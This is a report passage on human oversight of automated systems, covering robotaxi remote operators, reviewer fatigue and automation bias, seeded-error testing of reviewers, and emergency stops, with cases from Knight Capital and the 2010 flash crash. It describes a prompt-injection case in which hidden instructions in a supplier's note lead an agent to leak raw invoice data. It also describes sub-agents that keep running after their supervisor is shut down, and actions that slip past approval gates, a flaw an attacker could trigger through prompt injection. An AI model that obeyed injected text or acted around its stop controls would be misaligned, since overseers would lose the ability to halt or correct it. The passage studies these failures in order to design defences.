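Waymo was slow to disclose figures that would help outsiders judge its capacity. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company's representative at a regulatory conference on 9 January 2026 refused to give the number of stalled vehicles, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the count three weeks later. At the March hearing, according to SFCTA, its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles.

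Yet a worldwide figure was already public. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that on 17 February about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles, or for somewhat fewer vehicles on the road, since some are always charging or under repair. The agents answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously.

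All seven companies questioned in a Senate investigation refused to disclose how often their cars request help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Without knowing that rate and how long each request takes to handle, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether its 70 agents are busy 30% or 90% of the time. If each request took a minute, the agents could answer 4,200 an hour. The 829 vehicles in the blackout area would have used nearly all of that capacity if each had requested help once every 12 minutes, leaving almost none for other cities.

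Remote operators elsewhere oversee fewer vehicles each. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one operator for every three vehicles, and that the Chinese company Pony.ai had reached one for every 20 by early 2025. The operators' jobs may differ too much to compare these ratios directly. Driving a car out of trouble takes longer than confirming that a junction is clear, and an operator who has to watch continuously can cover far fewer cars than one who does either of those tasks.

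A higher ratio can also mean greater risk. Suppose the invented fleet's software improves until each vehicle asks for help only once every four hours. The same 12 operators can then cover 2,000 vehicles and still be 69% busy. But if a blackout makes every vehicle ask four times an hour, they face 8,000 requests an hour instead of the 4,000 they would have faced before. Because the company used the improvement to cut its staff per vehicle, it is less prepared for a shared failure. A regulator should therefore ask both how many vehicles each person covers and how many requests the team could handle in the worst hour the company can foresee.

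### Comparing the remedies

The invented fleet gives a rough idea of what each remedy would require in a blackout.

| Remedy | What the fleet would need | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Spare staff | 84 operators on duty, to keep utilisation at 80% | They would be only 10% busy on a normal day |
| Triage (urgent requests first) | A way to recognise the urgent ones. If they are 5% of the total, they use 28% of capacity | The other vehicles wait even longer |
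| Load limit | No more than about 160 vehicles on the road, to keep utilisation at 90% | The company loses most of its service |
| Safer defaults | Vehicles that resolve 86% of the extra-busy hour's requests alone | A bad default affects every vehicle |
| Early suspension | A decision within minutes | Vehicles still have to leave the road |

Spare staff cost least when several cities share them, because people who normally serve other cities can help during a local blackout. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Sharing staff would help much less if a faulty software update hit every city at once.

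Triage can help an ambulance get through even when the team is overwhelmed, provided that operators know which car is blocking it. The car may not detect that it is in the way, so the hotline has to connect to the same queue and needs its own staff. Operators can also save time by grouping requests. If 200 cars send the same request about dark traffic signals, it is better to make one well-informed decision for the whole area than to rush through each request separately.

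**Safer defaults** reduce the number of requests, as Waymo's blackout marking is meant to do. They can also make waiting less harmful. A system's safe state is the condition it falls back to when it is stopped or gets no answer. A car that waits at the kerb does far less damage than one that waits in the middle of a junction, so the choice of safe state affects how many operators a fleet needs. But a default has to suit the whole situation. A car that crosses dark junctions more decisively still has to obey police directing traffic by hand, as they did at some junctions during the blackout. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update in November 2026, partly because of problems at manually controlled intersections.

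Early suspension works best if the company sets the trigger in advance. In the hypothetical blackout, about 230 vehicles would be stopped after five minutes, 400 after ten and 710 after 30. An alert set at 100 requests in any five minutes would almost never go off by chance, but it would go off within two minutes of the blackout starting. It should count all requests, whatever the cause. An alert that counted only requests caused by dark traffic signals would have missed the incident on 4 July 2026, when Waymo cars blocked traffic in San Francisco again, this time because they had run out of charge (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*).

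**Load limits** keep a fleet within the number of vehicles that its staff could handle in an emergency. Koopman and Cummings both want extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size, and SFMTA wants companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow and to test them in exercises with the city. California now has some of the necessary powers. Its motor vehicle department can restrict fleet size when safety requires it, under rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that companies will also have to report when a vehicle gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a driver or retrieval, how long it was stuck, and whether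 others from the same manufacturer were stuck at the same time. These reports would have answered some of the questions about the blackout, but they would not have shown how many cars stood for ten minutes and then drove on.

The same rules require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, which limits how busy hotline staff can be. If the hypothetical team of 12 answered one-minute calls, about 3% of callers would wait longer than 30 seconds when staff were busy 69% of the time, and 35% would when staff were busy 90% of the time. Real emergency calls take longer than a minute, so hotline staff would need to be free more of the time to answer as quickly.

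The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, looked at Waymo's capacity before letting it expand. Its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff asked the company in May for its procedures during major disruptions. Waymo described its response teams, operational measures and messages to riders, and the commission approved the expansion in August. The published decision does not set a minimum number of operators or a maximum wait.

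### Limiting reviews per person

Overload is easy to see when stalled cars are waiting in a queue, but it can stay hidden when people approve decisions at a desk, because they can keep up by spending less time on each one. Suppose the food manufacturer's purchasing manager has four hours a day for approvals and needs five minutes to check an order properly, which allows 48 reviews. If the software sends 500 orders, the manager can still clear them all by spending about 29 seconds on each, and the records will show no backlog. This is called oversight saturation, when a system produces decisions faster than its overseers can examine them.

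A cap on reviews per person makes the overload visible. The manufacturer could send the manager at most 48 orders a day, starting with the ones where a mistake would cost most, and hold the rest. If held orders pile up, the software should stop creating orders that need approval until the manager catches up or someone else can help. The manufacturer should base the cap on how long a careful review takes, which it can measure on a quiet day. If the average time per review falls whenever the queue grows, the cap is too high.

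A cap suits decisions that can safely wait, such as next week's flour order. For a car blocking an ambulance, a cap would only lengthen the wait, so the company has to reduce the number of requests or find more people to answer them. Some organisations will find that their cap excludes most of the decisions they wanted people to review. They can hire more reviewers, let the system do less, or accept that a rule or a second model will check the rest.

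## Why reviewers miss errors and how to test them

If the food manufacturer caps the purchasing manager's queue at 48 orders a day, the manager has five minutes for each, but can spend all five on a bad order and still approve it. Reviewers miss errors for several reasons, some of which take effect within minutes and others over years. Extra time helps with only a few of these.

### How attention and skill fail

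Automation bias often starts with the order in which people receive information. Suppose the purchasing software proposes buying 20 tonnes of flour. The manager sees that figure first, looks for reasons it could be right, such as a coming holiday or a new customer, and stops looking once one seems to fit. A manager who had first worked out that the factory needed about 12 tonnes would have questioned the order at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this pull towards the first answer "anchoring". Automation bias can also lead people to overlook problems, because those who expect the software to flag them tend to look less carefully where it has flagged none.

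Approval fatigue is the tendency to check approval requests less carefully as they repeat. Checking takes effort and rarely turns up a problem, so people learn to approve familiar requests without reading the details. Software practitioners in the study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or time pressure more than trust in the agent.

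Reviewers are more likely to miss errors when approval prompts explain little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of file incidents involving AI agents and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, actions went ahead on automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, someone who approves a command to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often review fails.

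Attention also lapses when faults are rare. If 1% of orders are bad, a manager who reviews 48 a day will see a bad one about every two days. At 0.1%, it will be about once a month. The manager then has good reason to expect the next order to be fine, so may look less carefully and need stronger evidence before rejecting it. Improving the software can therefore make its reviewer worse at catching the remaining faults. Suppose the fault rate halves from 1% to 0.5%, and the share of faults the manager catches falls from 40% to 20%. Missed faults per 10,000 orders drop from 60 to only 40. They would have dropped to 30 if the manager had stayed as alert.

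A reviewer can also lose track of what an agent has been doing. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Partway through the job, hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only by knowing what happened several steps earlier, as someone who had done the work personally would.

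Reviewers lose skill more slowly than attention, but a night's sleep can restore only their attention. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. People learn from the routine cases that the machine takes over. A purchasing manager who has not negotiated a price for two years may no longer know what a reasonable price is.

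Mitchell and colleagues summarise the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". In reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they argue that people using a search engine evaluate results, while people using an agent are asked to authorise actions. This explains well why agents are harder to supervise, but it doesn't establish how much skill people lose or for how long. Some of the evidence they cite is people's own reports of struggling to stay engaged.

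### An experiment with faulty code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often programmers notice that an agent's finished work is wrong. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each did six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the fault. In the last two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

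The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with available results (39%). They were usually confident about the ones they missed, with a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 (79%).

Most of them did check the code. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did something beyond the compulsory check, but often it could not have revealed the defect:

| Step reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
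| Made some extra check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and then an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the task's example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it. A reviewer has to think of the refund test, run it and understand the result. In five tasks, the programmer misread evidence that was on the screen.

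Skill at the underlying work mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they recognised the defect, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, but some of that time probably went into repairing the code.

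After three tasks, the researchers told participants how well their solutions had done. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They made extra checks about as often as before but aimed them better, and their confidence hardly changed. The feedback, practice with the tasks, or both may have helped.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 40%. Overall, participants fixed close to 40% of silent defects whether the visible failure came earlier or later in the round. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence for a short-lived effect suggestive.

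The detection rate also depended heavily on the defect, ranging from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the refund task. The 39% average therefore applies to this set of defects, not to human review in general. The tasks were short, and one participant admitted checking less because little was at stake. On the other hand, two thirds of the tasks contained a fault. Most workplace reviewers see faults far less often, so they have less reason to stay suspicious.

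### Professionals and biased recommendations

Reviewers who often disagree with a machine may still fail to correct its errors. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to.

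The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

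The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, which discriminated. They favoured women when deciding alone, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants.

Yet they often went against the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that they found algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But the generic AI still changed who got chosen. Advice that people usually distrust can bias the overall result if it sways a few decisions in the same direction.

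The experiment reduced hiring to a few graded characteristics, so these effects may be larger or smaller in a real office. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well, both of which an employer could provide.

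### Skill loss in colonoscopy

The best-known field evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and a common measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. The AI ran only on some days. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

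The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to depend on the AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when using AI.

Other changes at the centres may have contributed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might just have changed their habits. The two centres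 with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, which could partly be chance, since unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have reallocated their skill. A doctor who can rely on AI to spot growths might pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The study cannot show whether the doctors improved at anything else, and it has no data on how long they inspected the bowel. In a reply, three members of the Polish team described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

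A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which is quicker to record than adenoma detection but less well validated. The share was 29.7% before the AI was introduced and 30.0% after it was removed. For the six experienced doctors it fell from 28.3% to 27.2%, though the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two.

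The doctors in the Polish study were switching between days with and without AI, while those in the Norwegian study had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. That would reassure a hospital that plans to withdraw its AI, but it would be less reassuring for an overseer who must take over when a system suddenly fails. That overseer has no time to readjust, and so is more like the Polish doctors.

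### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Judging first** is meant to counter anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which measures that made people think harder about AI advice reduced overreliance on it. However, early evidence suggests people may dislike systems designed this way.

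The method suits decisions that a person can estimate quickly. The purchasing manager can write down in less than a minute how much flour the factory needs, but a programmer can't write 500 lines of code just to compare them with the agent's. For long work, the reviewer could instead list the two or three most likely faults before opening it. Nobody has yet tested this version, but it would address the main weakness in the coding experiment, where people checked the code without first deciding what might be wrong.

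**Fewer requests** should reduce fatigue, but people may not examine the remaining ones more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action individually, and a second relied on an AI reviewer. A third set rules in advance to allow, ask about or forbid four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

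The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But the group that used them blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the unwanted actions still prompted them for a decision. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The groups' tools differed in several ways, so the smaller number of prompts may not have caused the worse result. Still, an organisation that removes prompts should test how people respond to the prompts that remain.

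**Independent information** has stronger support. Hossain and colleagues varied what 80 volunteers saw when approving an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Each of four groups had 20 people and made 240 decisions:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
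| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant earlier steps linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The log and the linked evidence came from a separate record of what the agent had done, so reviewers did not depend on the agent's own account. Most of the improvement came from providing more facts. Linking the relevant steps may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the uncertainty runs from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with the log and 7 of 30 with the linked evidence. Half the requests the volunteers reviewed were unsafe, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

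Better information also has drawbacks. People took about twice as long to decide with linked evidence as with a short description, and they rejected more of the safe requests. A company could reserve the full record for actions where a mistake would be serious.

Explaining how an algorithm works may do less to help reviewers catch its errors. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes its writers' own experiment, in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations even after receiving an explanation of the algorithm and using it over several rounds.

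**Decisions reserved for people** are meant to preserve their skill. Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Mitchell and colleagues propose something similar for people who oversee agents. Neither group has tested its proposal, and the Polish study gives some reason to doubt that such practice would be enough. The doctors there did nearly half of their examinations without AI after its introduction, and their detection rate in those examinations still fell. If the AI caused the decline, alternating between working with and without it was not enough to prevent it.

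Practice may work better with feedback. Once every two weeks, the purchasing manager could plan a day's orders without seeing the software's proposals, then compare the two sets and find out which was better. This would also regularly measure how well the manager can do the job alone.

Mitchell and colleagues list other measures, including enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and training in how to evaluate an agent's output. Most are sensible, but to know whether they work in its own offices, an employer has to compare how many errors its reviewers catch before and after each change.

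### Why approvals and overrides mislead

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 actions are faulty, and a reviewer catches 40% of the faults while wrongly rejecting 2% of the good actions. The reviewer catches 40 faults, misses 60 and blocks 198 good actions. The company's records will contain 238 rejections and an approval rate of 97.6%. Very different reviewers could produce the same record:

| Reviewer | Faults caught, out of 100 | Good actions blocked, out of 9,900 | Approval rate |
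|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 90 | 148 | 97.6% |
| The one in the example | 40 | 198 | 97.6% |
| Rejects at random | About 2 | About 236 | 97.6% |

A steady override rate can also hide a rise in missed faults. Suppose the fault rate doubles to 2% after a software update, while the reviewer grows tired and now catches only 20% of faults. The reviewer still catches 40 faults and blocks 196 good actions, so overrides fall only from 238 to 236, but missed faults rise from 60 to 160.

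A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, since the machine may have improved or the reviewer may have stopped checking. A high rate can come from people following their own preferences, as it did among the HR and banking professionals. Review times help a little. If they get shorter while the work gets more complex, someone should investigate, though reviewers also get faster with experience.

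These records can do harm if developers use them to train agents. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which tired people approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and training then rewards the agent for producing more of them. They don't show that this has happened, but the risk is a good reason to check approvals against an independent measure before treating them as signs of good work.

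### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known fault placed in the review stream to measure whether overseers catch it. Anthropic used this method to test approval decisions, and paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Whoever places the errors knows which items are faulty, so the result does not depend on discovering real faults later.

The manufacturer would begin with its own past mistakes. It might plant an order with a price ten times too high, a duplicate invoice, a supplier whose bank details have just changed, and an ingredient with an undeclared allergen. Each planted error should look like the software's normal output and arrive during ordinary work. A separate control must stop the error from taking effect if the manager approves it, and staff should remove it from the records afterwards.

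Reviewers' scores can depend heavily on which faults are planted in the test. In the coding experiment, the same people would have appeared to catch 8% of defects if the researchers had used only the hardest task, and 75% if they had used only the easiest. The manufacturer should therefore include some faults that are hard to notice and report the results for each kind of fault separately. Planted faults can't measure how well people catch faults that nobody has thought of, so auditors also need to examine a random sample of real approvals.

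Planted errors should be rare enough that reviewers don't start expecting them. If a manager reviews 48 orders a day, planting one error every second day would add about one percentage point to the fault rate. At that rate, one manager would need 100 working days to see 50 planted errors. Ten managers could see 50 between them in ten days, but their average result might hide one very poor reviewer. Telling reviewers immediately that they missed a planted error may make them more alert to the next, so feedback should wait until the measurement period ends.

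If reviewers catch 20 of 50 seeded errors, their estimated detection rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 54%. If they catch 80 of 200, the interval narrows to about 33% to 47%. Small tests can reveal serious failures but not modest changes. To detect a fall from 40% to 30% reliably, the manufacturer would need about 350 seeded errors before the change and 350 after.

The manufacturer also has to measure false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every seed. A second person can examine a sample of the rejected orders, without knowing who rejected them, and decide how many were good. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions under uncertainty, combines the two rates into one measure:

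*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faults the reviewer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good actions the reviewer rejects. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A higher *d′* means the reviewer is better at telling faulty actions from good ones, assuming the evidence for each follows a bell curve of the same width.

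The reviewer in the example, with 40% hits and 2% false alarms, has a *d′* of 1.80. Suppose a warning from management raises hits to 60% and false alarms to 6%. The *d′* is then 1.81, so the reviewer rejects orders more readily but is no better at judging them. In every 10,000 orders, the reviewer catches 20 more faults and blocks 396 more good orders. By contrast, the figures from Hossain and colleagues imply a *d′* of 1.26 with a short description and 1.77 with linked evidence. The better information seems to have improved people's judgment as well as making them more cautious.

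A test should track what happens after a reviewer detects an error. In the coding experiment, participants recognised four defects that they failed to fix. At the manufacturer, a manager might notice a bad invoice and report it to an inbox that nobody reads. A seeded invoice counts as caught only if somebody blocks the payment in time.

Reviewers should know that the company plants errors and what it will do with the results, but not when the errors will appear. Mitchell and colleagues point out that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start to focus on what is measured rather than on reviewing well. If bonuses depend on catching planted errors, reviewers may reject anything unusual. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed planted errors with a break, a change of task or more training.

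The manufacturer should use the lower end of the interval when estimating how much harm human review will prevent. After a test in which managers caught 20 of 50 seeds, it should plan for the possibility that they will miss 72 of every 100 bad orders. It then needs spending limits, delays or a way to cancel orders for the ones they miss.

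## Stopping a system, undoing its actions and taking over

Some bad orders will get past the purchasing manager, so the food manufacturer also needs a way to stop its software, undo what it has done and buy ingredients without it. The manufacturer has to make six choices in advance, because nobody will have time to make them during a fault.

| Choice | A possible answer for the purchasing software |
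|---|---|
| Who may order a stop? | Anyone monitoring the orders can pause it, but only the incident lead can restart it |
| What stops it automatically? | Spending more than a fixed sum in any ten minutes |
| What safe state follows? | No orders or payments go out, but staff can still read records and cancel orders |
| How does the stop reach other agents? | The company withdraws the login they all depend on |
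| What can staff undo? | Any order still in its thirty-minute hold, and most that have not shipped |
| Who does the work meanwhile? | Three buyers with a printed list of suppliers |

### Who may order a stop

An escalator has a red button that anyone may press to stop it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous systems, describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Any rider could have pressed the button, but doing so was nobody's job until the employee arrived.

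The manufacturer should therefore name someone on each shift who is expected to stop the software, while allowing others to stop it too. That person also needs to know what evidence is enough to justify stopping it. "Pause if spending doubles and you can't explain it within two minutes" is much easier to follow than "Stop if necessary". The vaguer instruction leaves them to weigh a visible disruption against a harm that may not be real, probably while a manager asks why deliveries are late.

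Perez also had two language models classify reports of harm involving AI, and found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly the technical means for AI agents and physical harms, and legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms. The figures depend on what the incident reports recorded, but they suggest that a company should check that it has both.

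### The cost of each minute at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of US share trading, more than $460 million in 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US market regulator, the SEC, explains how the loss happened.

Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, and a technician missed one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched the old function on, so incoming orders activated it. Sometime after 2003, Knight had disconnected the part that counted completed trades, so the function could not detect when an order was finished. Knight's system sent out millions of orders in response to 212 customer orders, which led to 4 million trades.

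Stopping a system takes as long as a person needs to notice a problem, decide what to do and act. Knight had early evidence of a problem in the 97 emails that its systems sent staff from about 8:01 a.m., which mentioned the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up. Their monitoring tool did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind as trading grew.

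Knight therefore spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. It had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running the old function too.

A loss of $460 million in 45 minutes is about $10.2 million a minute. The table applies that average to some invented response times:

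| Response | Notice | Decide | Act | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff must reach a manager for permission | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 1 minute | $123 million |
| Staff have authority and a written rule | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 minute | $31 million |
| An automatic limit blocks further orders | 1 second in all | | | $0.2 million |

The real loss would not have grown so evenly, since it also depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares. But the average is enough to show when to stop a system before diagnosing the problem. Suppose a needless disconnection would have cost Knight $1 million and finding the cause would have taken ten minutes. If the fault was real, waiting would have cost about $100 million, so disconnecting first made sense if the chance of a real fault was above about 1%.

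Even the three-minute response is expensive, so fast systems need automatic limits. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but nothing stopped new orders when the account exceeded it. The firm ended up about $3.5 billion long (holding shares it had bought) and $3.15 billion short (owing shares it had sold). At the average pace, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second. The firm knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because one of its trading groups already had one for some of its strategies.

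### Why markets pause automatically

US stock markets already had automatic halts on 6 May 2010, but a crash that day was too uneven to trigger them. According to the official account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. The program matched its pace to the amount of trading, without regard to price. Thirteen minutes later, it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.

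At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange where the contracts traded, paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and were nearly back to their earlier level by 3:08. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME is assessing its own safeguard, and we can't know what would have happened without the pause, but a pause plausibly helps when buyers have withdrawn faster than they can reassess.

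The pause covered only the futures contracts. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 individual shares and funds at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. The mutual fund's program also kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

Regulators responded by approving five-minute pauses for individual shares. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* explains that these took effect only after a trade at an extreme price, so a single mistaken trade could halt trading in a healthy share. Since 2013, a new system has prevented such trades by blocking any outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

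Regulators also tightened the halts that cover the whole market. The old thresholds were falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow Jones index. The SEC's investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* gives the current ones:

| Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous day's close | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | A 15-minute halt, if it happens before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | A 15-minute halt, if it happens before 3:25 p.m. |
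| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

The manufacturer could copy both kinds of limit, with a price band for each order and a cap on total spending.

### Safe states and agents that keep running

CME's pause is also a well-designed safe state. Trading stops, but traders can still correct their orders, and the market reopens with an auction that sets a new price. A stop that also locked traders out would have left the bad orders in place when the market reopened.

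Some systems cannot safely stop at an arbitrary moment. Perez contrasts the escalator with a process plant, such as a chemical works, which has to shut down in sequence. The purchasing software has a milder version of the problem. If it stops after paying a supplier but before recording the payment, someone may pay the supplier again. It should finish or cancel its current step, record which it did, and start nothing new.

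A stop signal should also pass down to any agents that the first agent has started. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which someone shuts down a supervising agent but the agents it launched keep running unseen. Sending the signal to all of them requires a complete list. Without that list, a company can still stop them by withdrawing the login they share. It can also issue permissions that expire every five minutes unless a central program renews them, so that a forgotten agent soon loses access. Both methods work best if the agents have logins that nothing else uses. Otherwise, stopping the agents could also stop other systems that use the same login, such as payroll.

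A stop button may let actions through even when it appears to work. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used software frameworks for building agents. In all five that have approval gates, a gate paused only its own branch of the work. For example, an agent might ask a manager to approve an order while a parallel branch pays the supplier. If the manager rejects the order, the agent may already have made the payment. Khan also found actions that took effect after a framework had reported a run as cancelled or timed out, and others that happened twice when a paused run resumed.

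When Khan connected real AI models to the frameworks, an action went ahead despite a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This did not happen in more natural customer service tasks, where the models made their changes one at a time, so it may be uncommon in everyday use. But an attacker could reliably cause it through prompt injection.

Khan's repair is a separate gate, outside the framework, that every action must pass through. It blocked all the violations in Khan's tests and added about a thousandth of a second to each change, but it can't stop an action that has another route to the outside world. Whatever product a company uses, it can test for the same four guarantees:

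- Nothing that needs approval happens while a decision is pending.
- A rejected action never happens.
- Resuming work does not repeat an action.
- Nothing further happens after the system reports that it has stopped.

The test should look for payments and messages that arrived at the other end.

### How PocketOS lost its database

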